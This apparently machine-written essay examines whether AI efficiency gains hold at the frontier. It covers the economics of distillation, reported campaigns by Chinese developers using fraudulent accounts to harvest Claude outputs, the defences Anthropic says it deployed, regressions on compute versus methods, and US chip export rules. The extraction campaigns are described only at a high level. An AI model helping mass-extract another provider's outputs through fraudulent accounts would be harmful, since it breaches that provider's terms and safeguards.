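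Suppose training a teacher costs 100 units of compute and distilling a student from it costs 3, as with DistilBERT. A developer that can use an existing teacher saves 97 units. A developer that has to train the teacher first pays 103 and gets a student slightly worse than the teacher it already has. If n students share one teacher, the cost per student is

100/n + 3

which comes to 13 units for ten students and 4 for a hundred. This is why closed developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers.

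*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, worked out when training a model by distillation beats training it directly on text. Distillation works better if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it usually does better to train the student directly. The experiments trained students to match the teacher's probabilities, so the exact thresholds don't apply to someone who can only buy written answers.

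At the frontier there is no better teacher to learn from. If a leader trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a follower matches it with 10^24, the tenfold saving is the product of two factors:

10 = s × m

Here, s is the saving from the follower's own methods, and m is the saving from copying. If m is 1, the follower has found a way to train ten times more efficiently, and the leader might be able to use it too. If m is 10, the follower's methods are no better than the leader's, and the leader has nothing to gain from them.

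The true value of m could be fairly small and still matter a great deal. After accounting for Ho's estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency, a factor of about three in the compute gap between matched models remains unexplained. Copying could account for all of it by saving about threefold, far less than the 33-fold it saved for DistilBERT. The followers would then need no secret advantage in method.

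Copying is unlikely to explain all the measured progress in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that some studies of algorithmic progress that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. However, these studies can exclude only models whose developers have disclosed how they made their training data.

### Allegations and denials

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from 23 February. It says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. The last column of this table applies Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

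| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |

Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek asked for reasoning and also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while MiniMax's model was still in training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is accurate, MiniMax clearly thought the newer version's outputs were worth training on.

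OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House China committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. By September, it had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

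The US government has made stronger claims than the companies. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "not a supplement" to the Chinese companies' development of AI but its "critical core", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

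According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1, so its claim to have needed very little computing power was false. That doesn't quite follow, because the claim could still be true of DeepSeek's own training run.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, but it also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory.

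Not all American companies agree with Anthropic and OpenAI. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories called distillation an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction, according to Caixin Global. These companies have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to open-weight developers, and the month after the letter Meta released an open-weight model trained partly by distillation.

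The accusers also have a stake, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the latest claims.

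The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Much of that work involved small models for particular jobs. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a study in which Kimi K3's reasoning on some prompts closely resembled that of closed models, though DeepSeek's did not. The researchers said the resemblance could not prove distillation.

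Some leading Chinese developers therefore very likely trained on the output of closed models. But none of these sources measures how much worse their models would have been without it.

### How much the copying was worth

The 34 to 85 billion tokens that Moonshot may have taken from Claude would be a lot for *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens for that stage. But Claude's tokens would be at most 0.3% of the about 30 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5 in all.

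Counting the compute that Claude used to write those answers changes little either. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, but suppose it has 100 billion active parameters. Writing 85 billion tokens would then take

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (85 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

which is also about 0.3% of Kimi K2.5's training compute. If the copied answers were worth much more than that, it is because they carry the results of Claude's own training, and there is no simple way to express that in FLOP.

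The best argument that copying has a small effect is that the big gains come after fine-tuning. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says that developers mostly use distilled text as a "cold start" to get a model's reasoning going. They then rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers are a poor substitute at this stage because they record choices that the model being trained would not have made. Copied answers also don't help much with the hard parts, which are building varied practice environments and checking the results reliably.

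Millidge also thinks a developer could replace the cold start by sampling many answers from its own model, keeping the correct ones and training on those, though this wastes some compute. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces, and it learned to reason, though somewhat awkwardly. A Chinese developer could also pay human experts to write worked answers, as American developers do. Millidge expects that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, so he knows the practice firsthand but is hardly neutral about it.

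Lambert similarly wrote in February that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese models gain from post-training, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation's value is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open datasets have struggled to get better results from stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works best.

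Three things make the effect look larger than this, the first of which is the use of models to write training tasks. Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest thing to get, especially prompts with environments suited to reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of such tasks. Another company's model could therefore ease one of the bottlenecks Millidge describes, even if the model being trained never imitates its answers.

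Distillation also seems to help most where followers are weakest. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, the physics test on which open-weight models trailed badly in April. A developer that has never trained a model for research physics can get its first few thousand worked examples from a leader's model, then start reinforcement learning from there. The small models distilled from R1 show that a good start can help a lot, though a model as large as Kimi K3 probably needs less help.

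Finally, a developer without enough chips can save research compute by using a rival's model. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a company can pay for answers as it needs them instead of buying a cluster to generate and filter its own data.

The agencies' advisory says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* covers a report by The Information that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began to release Astra only in September. If the report is right, a new teacher model can make a difference within a few weeks, and Lambert's objection about K3 is much weaker.

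No study from 2025 or 2026 settles how much copying contributed. Nobody has published a good experiment, which would train a large model with and without a closed model's output and put both versions through full reinforcement learning. Lambert and Millidge explain the mechanism in far more detail than the US agencies do, and their explanation makes the phrase "critical core" look like an exaggeration. Even so, most of what they say is compatible with copying having reduced the compute needed by a factor of two or three.

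### What would show whether followers depend on teachers

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). If a follower did surpass every model it could have learned from, at least its progress beyond those models would have to be its own work.

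But a student model can outperform its teacher and still depend on it. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers and then improve through practice. Kimi K3 came first on one test of automating office software in July, so Moonshot must have added something there, but we can infer little from one narrow test about how much of the model's general ability came from elsewhere. A follower that led on a broad set of private tests for months would be much stronger evidence of independent progress.

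A more informative test is to cut off distillers' access and see how the lag changes. Something like this began in October 2026, when Anthropic announced stronger defences for Claude's reasoning traces, which it considers the most valuable data for distillers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricts how these traces can move between accounts, uses an automatic filter to block extraction attempts, and bans or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic reported that distillers were getting 90–99% less data, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

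The defences also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Developers using the newest models can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*. The reported reduction is based on internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will work, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

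In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a report by The Information that hidden reasoning had become a problem for DeepSeek. It put the lag at three to six months in September and suggested that it could grow to nine. If that happened, and lost access to teachers were the only cause, we could work out roughly how much copying had been worth. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 40-fold a year, with fourfold growth in training compute and tenfold growth in efficiency. A follower that loses a saving of m then falls back by

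ln(m) / ln(40) years

A threefold saving in compute corresponds to 3.6 months of lag, and a tenfold saving to 7.5 months. If the lag rose from six months to nine, that would mean copying had cut the compute followers needed by a factor of about 2.5. A rise from three months to nine would mean a factor of about 6.3.

It is too early to do this calculation with real data. The nine months are a projection, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same months. Anthropic also released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. The cut-off was only partial, since the sources cited by IBTimes UK say Anthropic's defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models. Developers still have whatever they collected earlier, so their October and November models are weak evidence of how they would do without teacher models.

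How the lag grows would be as informative as how much it grows. If distillation gives followers a fixed advantage, losing it should set them back once, and the lag should then stay at its new level. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts something like this, a temporary setback that hurts independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. If followers instead need a teacher model for each new capability, the lag should keep growing until they have one again.

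### Other ways that methods spread

Even if distillation were completely banned, followers could still learn a lot from the leaders. Epoch AI observes that many of the most important innovations, including transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have a great deal of compute. Followers can reproduce these ideas for much less than it cost to find them.

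Closed developers also benefit from published papers like those that let Moonshot build on DeepSeek's experiments. They can adopt anything useful in such papers while publishing little themselves.

People take methods with them when they change jobs, though this probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The author guesses that pay is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

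Knowing that something can be done also helps a follower a great deal. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but the model's release in September 2024 showed every other developer that training a model to reason at length was worth the compute. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. A follower that knows an approach works doesn't have to spend its budget on the alternatives that the leader tried and dropped.

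Data also moves between developers indirectly. The House report found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own open-weight model, Inkling. If Kimi had learned some of its skills from Claude, Inkling may have acquired them through Kimi, without Thinking Machines using Claude. Reasoning traces are now so common on the web that Millidge doubts Microsoft's claim that it removed them all from a recent model's training data.

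A follower that learns a leader's method, rather than copying its capability, does need less compute, and its training compute figure doesn't leave out the compute used by a teacher model. But the leader already uses the method, so the follower's lower compute use doesn't show that the leader could go further on the chips it has. Only methods that followers invented and leaders have not yet adopted can show that. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published ways of compressing attention that may be examples, and any leading developer can now test them in a much larger run.

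## Whether efficiency gains carry over to the frontier

The lag cannot test premise 4, that what works for catching up also works at the frontier, because a follower's run only shows how much a method saves at the follower's scale. The savings may differ in the leaders' largest runs. In the most detailed statistical evidence against the premise, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. But between 2023 and 2025, leading developers released far better models without using much more compute to train them. Much of this conflict comes from differences in which models are counted as the frontier.

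### The regression behind the 80–90% figure

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, corrected it for guessing and converted it to *log-odds*, ln(y/(1 − y)), which keep rising as a score nears 100%. They then fitted this equation to 809 models:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

C is training compute. The release dates are divided into three periods, and models from the same period share a period term. Models from the same company share a developer term, and the residual covers whatever is specific to a single model. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

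Dividing any of the other terms by β turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute, so methods shared across the field had improved efficiency by a factor of

M = 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5-fold a year.

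A *Shapley decomposition* divides the variation in scores among the terms of the regression. It adds the terms in every possible order, records how much each one improves the fit, and averages the results. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all models and 45% among major developers. Developer effects explain 14–34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3–10%. Nearly half the variation in the full sample remains after these terms, as differences between individual models.

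The 80–90% figure is compute's share of the top model's score, not a result of the Shapley decomposition. That share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B in the first period to 88% for GPT-4.5 in the last. It depends on the level of compute chosen as the starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published shares match a starting point near 10^18 FLOP. Starting at 10^22 FLOP would change them to about 52% and 81%.

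The growth in scores doesn't have this problem. The next table gives the change in log-odds between the first and last top models, and between an early model that passed a score of 15% and the smallest later one to do so:

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
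| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the 5,000-fold rise in compute more than accounts for the gain in capability. Below the frontier, better methods made up for a 50-fold fall in compute, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

Part of the 50-fold fall comes from how the study counts compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and using distillation to retrain what was left. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so it seems to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

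### What the regression assumes

Shared progress adds the same 0.7 in both columns of the table, because the equation multiplies everyone's compute by the same M. The table therefore doesn't show that methods help small models and only compute helps large ones, so it doesn't refute premise 4. The regression assumes that shared gains carry over to the frontier, and the estimated gains were small next to the growth in compute.

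According to the equation, a leader that had stayed at Llama 2 70B's compute and adopted the shared methods would have ended far below GPT-4.5's 85%, but it would still have risen from 30% to about 46%.

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of compute had changed over time, as it would if newer methods worked better at larger scale. The slope β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't clearly show that efficiency gains shrink with scale, and the rise in β, if real, would suggest that they grow.

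The study's separate regressions for large and small models suggest a much larger gain for the large ones. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, β is 0.47 and the last period's effect is 0.80. With these values, the formula for M gives a shared gain of about 51-fold, compared with only 1.7-fold for the 61 smaller models. These numbers are very rough, since moving both large-model coefficients by one standard error produces anything from 8-fold to more than 1,000-fold. Still, anyone who uses this study against premise 4 has to explain why its results for large models point in the premise's favor.

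### Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 as endpoints

The 5,000-fold rise depends on two models, and neither is a good choice. Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier in 2023. It scores 113.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is a guess from the website LifeArchitect.ai and is about ten times Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26.

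The next table shows how much the choice matters. The last column assumes that methods improved 7.5-fold, as in the regression, and gives compute's share of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale:

| Start and end | Growth in compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, study's figures | 5,000-fold | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 | 480-fold | 75% |
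| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, Epoch's figures | 18-fold | 59% |

With GPT-4 as the starting point, better methods account for about two-fifths of the progress. Compute still accounts for a larger share, but not for almost all of it.

The overestimate for GPT-4.5 may also explain why the study finds the model inefficient for its size. With Epoch's lower figure in the regression and the coefficients unchanged, GPT-4.5 comes out slightly more efficient than OpenAI's other models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the benefit of pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored at least as well as that trend predicted.

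Mertens and colleagues know that the guessed figures are weak, so they repeat the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, and compute still contributes the most. But they list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which fits the formula 6 × N × D only if N includes all 671 billion of its parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure, compute grew about fourfold from Llama 2 70B instead of 80-fold, and with the same β it contributes only about 0.5 of a gain of 1.8 in log-odds.

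So with the corrected figure, the check meant to support the compute view favours methods instead. But DeepSeek-V3 was behind the best closed models and may have gained from copying, so the check doesn't test the frontier.

The study has other limits. Most of its 809 models are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models, so it covers far fewer than 809 separate training runs. It relies mainly on one exam, on which GPT-4.5 already scored 85%. Repeating the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems gave a larger shared gain of 11-fold, with compute still dominant. The analysis excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on inference compute. Frontier progress appears to depend less on scale when those models are included.

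Nor did anyone assign compute to these models at random, so Whitfill's objection to the 2024 estimate applies here too.

### Better models from similar amounts of compute

Leading developers have more or less carried out the direct test of frontier progress, by applying new methods without much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

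To turn their higher scores into efficiency gains, we need to know how many ECI points extra compute buys. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4 with 18 times the compute. If compute produced the whole gain, that is about 9 points for each tenfold increase. Llama 3.1 gives a similar answer. Its 405-billion-parameter version scored 13.6 points above the 8-billion one with about fifty times the compute, or 8 points per tenfold increase. Using 9 points, the gain over GPT-4 is

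gain = 10^(points/9) ÷ (compute relative to GPT-4)

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Points above GPT-4 | Efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 15.6 | 34-fold | 6-fold |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 140-fold | 8-fold |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-5 figure is speculative. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points, enough to change either total gain about threefold. Even so, the yearly rates are close to Ho's best guess of tenfold, which he based mostly on models below the frontier. If these rates are roughly right, leaders improved in this period about as fast as premise 4 implies.

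The index's growth over time suggests something similar. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis finds that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 a year for other models since GPT-4. Capability therefore rose fastest while the best models' training runs hardly grew.

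### New methods or compute spent elsewhere

GPT-5's smaller final run doesn't mean that OpenAI used less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Better methods may have taken a lot of research compute to find.

Reasoning training explains much of the jump. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the reinforcement-learning techniques that followed, a developer could match that model's performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

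OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data to do so while competitors were catching up. Anthropic's smaller models were a particular worry. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024 and saw this as "a big disaster".

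Removing a one-off tenfold saving from the gains in the table leaves about 3-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14-fold for GPT-5, or roughly 2-fold and 3-fold a year. These rates are closer to the slower estimates of algorithmic progress, so a single invention may account for much of the faster pace at the frontier.

The invention of reasoning models was a real efficiency gain in training. Chips that existed in 2023 could have trained one, but hardly anyone knew how. This is stronger evidence for Sutskever's kind of headroom, which depends on methods nobody has yet found, than for headroom from existing methods.

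Some of the gain also came from inference compute, because reasoning models write much longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning tokens all increased within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. It found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so training can reinforce correct ones.

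The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not trained much for this setup. The data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a change in pace could be hard to detect. Still, a general improvement in methods should have produced at least some acceleration on this test.

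Reasoning models don't explain the whole acceleration either. The *LessWrong* post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that METR's time horizons began to grow faster around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Several models that don't reason at length are on the faster trend. In Epoch AI's data, the top score among non-reasoning models rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points in the next ten and a half months. Better data is one possible cause, but none of these analyses identifies it.

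### How far reinforcement learning can go

A developer can shift compute to reinforcement learning only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it in eight months. After that, each further increase would take about as much additional compute as enlarging the whole training run, and continued growth at that rate would soon require new chips. Epoch wrote in September 2025 that the pace could probably not last much more than a year.

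The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* draws the same conclusion about capability. If growth in reinforcement learning is behind the faster progress, progress should slow when that growth does. The post also mentions Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress and thinks inference compute has been the main driver. On his view, progress would soon return to its pre-2024 pace. This had not happened on Epoch AI's index by summer 2026, when the line of 14 points a year still fit the record scores up to June.

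Studies of reinforcement learning suggest that it has diminishing returns for any one base model. Khatri and colleagues proposed a scaling law in 2025 in which performance follows an S-shaped curve. Such a curve can be written

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gets the model halfway from R₀ to R_max, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid produces 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that only to 99%.

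Reinforcement learning can produce better results when it starts from a better base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had different amounts of pre-training but the same amount of reinforcement learning. The models with the lowest loss after pre-training did best, and the relationship became more regular as reinforcement-learning compute increased. The paper fits this relationship only on problems of intermediate difficulty, so it may not hold for the hardest tasks. But if reinforcement learning works best on a strong base, a leading developer cannot keep replacing pre-training with it.

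### Whether training runs have grown again

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. If leading developers have used larger runs, their capability gains since then are weaker evidence that they can improve their models without more compute.

The public record doesn't settle whether efficiency gains carry over to the frontier. Epoch AI reports on its trends page, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But that trend follows the five largest training runs at any time, which often don't produce the best models. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

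People on forums have filled the gap with guesses. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that much larger models reappeared in late 2025, probably with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and may have used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pre-training compute. It also suggests that these models used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and suggests GPT-5.5 might be similar.

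If the guess for GPT-5.5 is right, it took about 20 times as much compute as GPT-5. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that would add nearly 12 points, more than the 8.7-point gain Epoch AI reports, so scale alone could explain the whole improvement. If OpenAI used about as much compute as it did for GPT-5, methods and inference explain all of it. The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore the better test of premise 4, since there are at least some estimates of the compute used.

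### Methods the leaders may already have

Even if methods carry over, a follower's efficient model may contain nothing new to the leader. Outsiders can rarely check, because OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much less about how they train their models than DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish detailed reports. A technique can look new when an open-weight developer announces it even if a closed developer has already used it for a year.

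OpenAI had reasoning training, the biggest efficiency gain of recent years, before DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's success with it is weak evidence that OpenAI had unused potential. GPT-5 is better evidence of room for improvement than any open-weight model, because OpenAI used a smaller training run to surpass its own earlier best.

A leader may gain little from a method it lacks. Suppose a follower publishes a way of handling attention that cuts the compute for a training run by 30%, and a leader has a private method that cuts the same compute by 25%. Switching would take the leader from 75 units of compute to 70, a reduction of about 7%. The follower's 30% figure would be correct, but adding it to the leader's own gains would overstate how much further the leader could cut its compute.

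We can't use the regression by Mertens and colleagues to determine which developers have the better methods. It estimates that OpenAI gets about 10 times as much from its compute as small developers do, Alibaba's Qwen team 7 times as much, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. The standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as the estimated effect, and an overcount of DeepSeek-V3's compute makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, at about 61 times, although neither led the frontier.

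The study contains one hint that the leading companies could still use compute more efficiently. Among models from the same major developer, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth, after accounting for release period. Mertens and colleagues suggest this could mean that better model design would still bring large gains. Some of the spread must come from specialised models and luck, so a developer could not expect its next flagship model to be 41 times as efficient.

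Cases in which a leader adopted a method from an open model are more convincing, and there are some. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published rotary position embeddings, a way of giving a model the position of each token in a text, along with an open model called RoFormer. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a closed model with 540 billion parameters, lists the technique among its design choices and cites Su's paper.

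A later example is OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to its model card, OpenAI extended the amount of text the model can handle with YaRN, a method that outside researchers had developed on Meta's Llama models in 2023. This shows that a leading closed developer tests and adopts methods from the open community, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI used YaRN in GPT-5, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model.

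Neither method cut training compute several-fold. Both mainly helped models handle position and long texts, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes to the transformer improved efficiency less than twofold. There seems to be no public case of a leader saving most of its compute with a follower's invention. If OpenAI or Google retrained a flagship model with DeepSeek's attention method and reached the same score on half the compute, that would be good evidence that efficiency gains carry over to the frontier. Closed developers have little reason to publish such a result, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

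## What happens when trailing developers run short of compute

If ideas were the only limit on progress, taking chips away from a developer would not slow it down. US export controls have tested this since about 2022, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. They are a poor test because outsiders don't know how much computing power each company has, and several other things changed along with the chip rules.

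### What Chinese developers could buy

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first export controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing those connections in the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the 2023 rule replaced this criterion with performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing speed divided by its area. That ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 for China instead. In December 2024, a rule in the Federal Register added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips.

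Washington also halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. In July, Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to resume sales after a three-month pause. By mid-August, Beijing had warned Chinese companies against buying the H20, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly seven times as many as the H20. Particle News' *Chinese AI leaders see less than 20% chance of overtaking US*, an automated news summary, mentions reports that Beijing urged some companies to pause their H200 orders, which would mean that China caused part of the shortage itself.

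### What they could rent

Chinese developers could also use chips they were not allowed to import by renting them abroad. Before November 2026, US rules required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A data-centre company in Malaysia or Indonesia fell into neither group, so it could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

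Remote access became a large business. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that it could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Singh also reports a claim posted on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. The claim may be wrong. If it is right, the controls made the best chips scarcer and harder to get but did not stop Chinese developers from using them.

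On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its chip export controls to rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre changes how it uses them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence regardless of the customer.

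Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

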